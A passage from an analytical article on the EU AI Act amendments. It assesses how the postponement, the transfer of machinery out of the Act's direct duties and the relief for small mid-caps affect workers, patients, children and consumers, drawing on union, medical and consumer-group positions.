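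This verdict fits most of the reliefs. An SMC will not decide whether to develop a product based on saving €2,000 a year, and a shorter registration form saves almost nothing. But Raposo does not discuss the machinery transfer, which changes the law that manufacturers must follow and the body that may certify their products. The delay is also worth more than Raposo suggests. A company that sells a high-risk system in 2027 avoids some running costs during the extra months, and if the system's design stays the same, the grace period may exempt it from the high-risk duties altogether.

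### The cost of changing the rules

Companies that prepared early gain least from the delay. Kilian and colleagues found that some growing start-ups had begun adapting to the expected standards in mid-2023, more than four years before the new start date for Annex III systems. Unless a company can give its compliance staff other work, keeping them through the 16-month delay at €100,000 a year costs about €133,000, which a competitor that waited can spend on its product.

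Early preparation is still useful, because the requirements for Annex III systems are essentially the same as before. Some healthcare and legal technology companies also told Kilian and colleagues that regulation could increase trust in their products. They can still advertise their compliance, but they will compete for longer with companies that do not have to comply.

Manufacturers of regulated products do not yet know what the Commission's delegated acts will require. Companies in the study estimated that implementing a single technical standard usually takes about 12 months, even with outside help. Machinery makers may have at most four months to adapt to their new AI requirements. A large group can prepare for several possible versions of the rules, but a company with 60 employees may have to choose one or postpone its product.

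The final law reduces this risk by letting machinery makers use the AI Act's standards until machinery law has its own. A small manufacturer that has already prepared for the AI Act can therefore keep most of its work, if those standards are ready in time. A manufacturer that stopped preparing in May 2026 because it believed the transfer had removed the AI requirements may have to start again.

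## What changes for workers, patients and consumers

Workers who operate AI-controlled machinery face the most uncertainty under the final law, because the Commission has yet to write the rules that will protect them. Patients and children will still be protected directly by the AI Act's rules for medical devices and toys, but a year later than planned. Parliament's March position could have left patients and children worse off than these workers are now, because it set no deadline for replacement rules.

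The lawmakers had estimates of what companies would save, but no estimates of the harm. *The Digital Omnibus* (Social Europe, 2025) criticizes the wider package for lacking a substantiated risk analysis.

### The unions' forklift

In August 2026, Ståhl and Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) based their case on a hypothetical incident involving a forklift whose AI is supposed to detect people and trigger the emergency brake. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the AI fails to detect them, and the driver brakes just in time. Afterwards, neither the driver nor a safety representative can find out whether the sensors, the training data or the AI itself was at fault.

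The final law cancelled the AI Act's direct duties for such machines before those duties took effect, and the duties meant to replace them do not exist yet. Manufacturers may follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot "create a protection that the legislation itself does not guarantee".

If machinery law does not require a manufacturer to examine its training images, an authority cannot punish the manufacturer for ignoring a standard that recommends doing so.

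The forklift is a less convincing example of what drivers have lost. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events, but it gives drivers no right to see the logs, which would mainly help an authority investigating the accident. The forklift's AI might also not have counted as high-risk under the 2024 Act if its model stays fixed after training, because the machine would then need no outside check. The Machinery Regulation does have rules for self-evolving machines, though they do not cover the quality of training data. Ståhl and Romani omit these rules when they write that the regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations.

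industriAll Europe, a federation of trade unions in mining, manufacturing and energy, traces part of the problem to 2023. While lawmakers were negotiating the Machinery Regulation, they cut the categories of machinery that need an outside check from 25 to six. AI in the other categories therefore generally avoids high-risk status, whichever section machinery law is in. Moving machinery back to Section A would not help the people who work with those machines.

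### The reply, and what remains of the objection

Machinery law still requires forklift manufacturers to prevent their vehicles from hitting people, whether a person, a sensor or an AI system controls the brake. The European Parliament and Council have also ordered the Commission to ensure protection "consistent with" the AI Act by 2 August 2028. The Act's own duties for products would not have begun before that date.

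The transfer therefore removes no AI Act duty that would otherwise protect workers in 2026 or 2027. The postponement delays protection by a year for workers, lift passengers and patients alike. The "two-year limbo" that Ståhl and Romani describe is a period of uncertainty about what protection workers will have in 2028.

If the Commission were late, a mechanic who services lifts would have the AI Act's protection from August 2028, while a forklift driver would have only the existing machinery rules until the Commission finished its work.

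A weak set of rules would be harder to correct. Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act but cannot amend it. If they blocked one because it protected workers poorly, those workers would have no new AI rules until the Commission tried again, so lawmakers might accept a weak act near the deadline. Ståhl and Romani want the Commission to act well before 2028, set a timetable and explain publicly how it will carry over each safeguard. That would give Parliament time to object and manufacturers time to prepare.

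The Commission can add requirements for machines but not duties for employers, so even thorough rules adopted on time would leave a gap. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace, but this duty no longer applies to high-risk AI in machinery. EU health and safety law separately requires employers to consult workers when they introduce new technology, so a safety representative should still be told about a new AI forklift, for example.

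### Where the unions got their way

The union federation industriAll Europe had objected to moving machinery and eleven other product laws, including the one on personal protective equipment, in a letter to members of Parliament, the Commission and France's representatives in Brussels. After the April talks failed, it told the Commission that the plan rested on a "mistaken assumption" that product safety law alone could deal with the risks of AI.

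In the end, only machinery moved out from under the AI Act's direct duties. A miner might wear a breathing mask with AI that warns of a failing filter, and work beside a loader with AI that brakes for people. If both systems are high-risk, the Act's direct duties will apply to the mask from August 2028, while the loader will be subject to whatever rules the Commission has written by then.

The unions also worried about the definition of "safety component". industriAll Europe warned Kokalari that narrowing it further could amount to covert deregulation. The definition in the final law covers AI-supported braking, which Parliament's version might have excluded, but Ståhl and Romani still fear that a future change could exclude it.

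Many workers will encounter AI in software before they encounter it in a machine. Programs that screen job applicants, allocate tasks or monitor performance fall under Annex III, so the carve-out does not affect these programs, but workers have to wait 16 months longer for the safeguards. In a statement that industriAll Europe published, Isabelle Schömann, the ETUC's deputy general secretary, said the original Act had done little to ensure that employers respect workers' rights when they introduce AI, and called for a separate law on AI at work.

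### What doctors and patient groups told Parliament

On 10 March 2026, eight days before the committee vote, the Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME), which represents 36 national medical associations, and the European Hospital and Healthcare Federation (HOPE) wrote to members of Parliament. Their *Open letter to safeguard safe, transparent, and accountable AI for Medical Devices* (2026) argued that medical device law was not designed for systems that learn from data. A model's performance can decline after sale, for example, or its training data may not represent the patients it is used on.

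CPME and HOPE also wanted every notified body to check the same things. They warned that without the AI Act, the quality of an assessment would depend on how each body approached AI. A hospital might then buy software whose training data an assessor had examined closely, while a hospital in another country bought a similar product that had passed a more superficial check.

Health Action International, a non-profit that campaigns on access to medicines and health technology, warned in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that under the plan AI medical devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose any "meaningful high-risk obligations". In its view, copying the AI Act's requirements into device law would not close the gap. The day before the plenary vote, CPME's president, Ole Johan Bakke, rejected the technology sector's motto "move fast and break things" as a model for medicine, in CPME's *‘Move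 fast and break things’ must not endanger patient safety* (2026).

The hospitals' position deserves some weight because it went against their immediate interest. Parliament's plan would have ended their own duties under the AI Act for these devices. The hospitals may have expected strict duties for manufacturers to save them trouble later, since a hospital that buys faulty software has to deal with the consequences.

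MedTech Europe, the device manufacturers' association, disputed in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that Parliament had deleted or weakened the requirements on human oversight, transparency, robustness, data governance and logging. It said Parliament had only moved them into the assessment that specialised notified bodies already carry out under device law.

That defence holds for the software itself only if a disputed sentence in Parliament's text took effect without a delegated act. The sentence turned Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act into requirements of device law. The defence does not hold for hospitals' duties, which Parliament did not replace.

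### What patients keep, and for how long

The final law keeps medical devices under the direct duties, which disappointed MedTech Europe. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the association attributed the exemption for industrial AI to sustained German pressure and noted that medical devices had not received one.

Some patients will benefit later than others. Under the grace period, a hospital may go on buying older, unchanged stroke software without the new safeguards. The 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities may not cover every public hospital, because the Act does not define "public authorities". Patients' protection could therefore depend on who runs the hospital, even when their scans are the same.

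This protection may not last, because a separate proposal would move medical devices to Section B. In a joint letter of 15 July, CPME's *The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (2026), organisations of doctors, pharmacists, hospitals, consumers and digital rights advocates asked lawmakers to reject the proposal. They pointed out that hospitals' AI duties and the protection of fundamental rights "have no basis" in device law, and predicted that the move would weaken other safeguards.

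A draft opinion in Parliament's internal market committee supports the signatories by rejecting the move, even though that committee helped write the March position that would have made it. Parliament is due to vote in December on the revision of device law, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Whatever Parliament decides, the direct duties that protect patients will remain unless the Council agrees to remove them.

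### Children, smartwatches and household machines

Consumer groups had opposed the idea before Parliament took it up. In October 2025, a month before the Commission published its proposal, the German consumer federation vzbv (2025) warned against deleting Annex I. Digital rights groups objected to reopening the Act at all. Amnesty International's open letter *Safeguard the AI Act* cites a July 2025 joint letter making this objection, published by the digital rights network EDRi.

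After the vote on 26 March, the European consumer organisation BEUC said that toys, smartwatches and medical devices could fall outside the rules (*Narrowed AI Act scope risks fragmentation and leaves major consumer risks unaddressed*, 2026). It welcomed Parliament's decision to keep the registration duty and, more cautiously, the ban on sexual deepfakes.

Children's groups joined the campaign before the final talks. In *The AI Act must remain a horizontal framework* (2026), BEUC and three other organisations, including the children's rights foundation 5Rights, argued that removing toys would undermine the new toy safety law, which relies on the AI Act to deal with AI risks. The final law keeps toys in Section A, so providers of toys with high-risk AI will have to consider possible harm to under-18s.

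This helps fewer children than the campaign might suggest. AI that stops a ride-on car at the top of a staircase is clearly a safety component. A chatbot in a doll is meant to entertain, so it counts as a safety component only if its failure endangers the child. A chatbot might tell a child to swallow a battery, but a manufacturer could argue that bad advice is not a "failure or malfunctioning" of the system. To be high-risk, the toy must also be a type that needs an outside check. A doll outside the high-risk category still has to comply with toy law, and the AI Act still bans systems that exploit children's vulnerability to cause significant harm.

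In its first reaction to the May agreement, *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026), BEUC expressed relief that consumer devices would stay under the AI Act. That relief may be premature for smartwatches, because under the new rule for radio equipment, a watch that calls an ambulance when its wearer falls could avoid high-risk status if it needs an outside check only because of its radio signal.

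The same statement criticised the exemption for machinery, a category that includes some household products. A robot lawnmower, for example, may use a camera to stop its blades when a child comes near. Its owner depends more on the manufacturer and the authorities than a forklift driver does, because the owner has no employer to arrange training and no safety representative to ask questions.

Consumers gain from the ban on nudifier apps, which also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It applies to systems made for either purpose, and to general image generators that foreseeably produce such material because their providers have not taken adequate precautions. Koever reports that users of the chatbot Grok made millions of sexual deepfakes within days at the start of the year. Ana Ornelas of the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance fears that limiting the ban to "identifiable"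 people could open loopholes. For instance, a provider might claim that nobody could recognise the woman in a cropped photograph.

BEUC also accused lawmakers of allowing "uncontrolled processing" of sensitive data. This goes too far, because companies must meet six conditions to process such data. Its complaint that the shorter registration entry reduces transparency is fairer. In June, the European Parliament said the changes maintained the Act's "main provisions and risk-based approach", which is true for toys and medical devices but not for machinery.

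### Complaints, incident reports and access to documents

Article 2(2) applies only a few of the AI Act's provisions to high-risk AI in Section B products. They do not include the provisions on complaints, incident reports and fundamental-rights oversight, which help people enforce their rights. The table compares machinery with products that remain in Section A.

| Safeguard in the AI Act | Section A products | Machinery | Must the new machinery rules reflect it? |
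|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may complain to an authority about a breach (Article 85) | Yes | No | No |
| Providers report serious incidents (Article 73) | Yes; for medical devices, only breaches of fundamental rights | No | Yes |
| Bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents (Article 77) | Yes | No | No |
| Employers inform workers before using the system (Article 26) | Yes | No | No |
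| Deployers keep the logs they control (Article 26) | Yes | No | No |

Parliament's plan would have removed these safeguards for all twelve product laws, without requiring the Commission to replace any of them.

The loss of the complaint right matters least. Article 85 lets anyone complain but does not guarantee a decision, and EU market surveillance law already requires authorities to have procedures for following up complaints about dangerous products, including machines. But the grounds for complaint differ. Until the Commission adds AI requirements, poor training data does not in itself breach machinery law, so a worker has to show that the machine is unsafe.

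Incident reports matter more, because authorities can use them to spot the same fault in several factories. Machinery makers must already alert the authorities when a product presents a risk. Article 73 adds fixed deadlines, generally 15 days after the provider learns of a serious incident and 10 if someone has died. The new machinery rules must reflect this article, but because they can cover only health and safety, they may not be able to require reports of discrimination.

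The gap is clearest in fundamental-rights oversight. Suppose an equality body suspects that a metal press stops too often for workers with dark skin. If the press came under Section A, the body could request the AI documentation through the market surveillance authority, which would have to obtain it from the manufacturer if necessary. Because machinery is outside Section A, the body must rely on its powers under other laws. The final law leaves those powers intact, but they differ between countries, and some bodies may be unable to make a manufacturer hand over technical files.

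Article 110 still allows consumer organisations to sue on behalf of groups of people over breaches of the AI Act involving Section B products. But a lawnmower manufacturer, for example, has hardly any obligations under the Act left to breach, because the direct duties no longer apply.

Injured people can still claim compensation. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, courts presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question. If the machinery rules come late, an injured worker will have fewer such requirements to rely on. Logs also make evidence easier to find, and CPME and HOPE argued for keeping the logging duty for medical devices partly because logs are useful in liability disputes.

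### When the provider is a small mid-cap

The relief for small mid-caps removes no safety requirement, but the consumer groups vzbv and BEUC opposed it. While vzbv rejected weaker rules for mid-caps, BEUC complained that lawmakers had extended privileges "disproportionately" to larger companies.

Simplified documentation could make inspections harder. A provider of recruitment software normally assesses its own system, so an authority may first see the file after a rejected applicant complains. If the form requires only a short summary of the training data, an inspector might not notice that the data included few older applicants. Article 74 gives authorities access to the full documentation and the data sets, so an inspector who demands them would lose time but no evidence.

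The greater danger is that a company records only what the Commission's form requires. An inspector cannot obtain records the company never made, and the staff who remember how they selected the data may have left. Article 11 still requires documentation clear and comprehensive enough for authorities to judge compliance, so the Commission has a legal reason not to make the form too short.

Lower fine ceilings may also deter companies less, but authorities can still order a company to withdraw a product. For a company with one main product, that may cost more than the old maximum fine. The lower ceiling is more likely to matter for a company with many products, which can survive losing one.

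The number of employees is also a poor guide to how much harm an AI system can do. A firm with 300 people can sell recruitment software that screens millions of applicants, while a much larger manufacturer may sell a few dozen specialised machines a year. An authority setting a fine must consider how many people the breach affected, but the fine for a small mid-cap still cannot exceed the lower ceiling.
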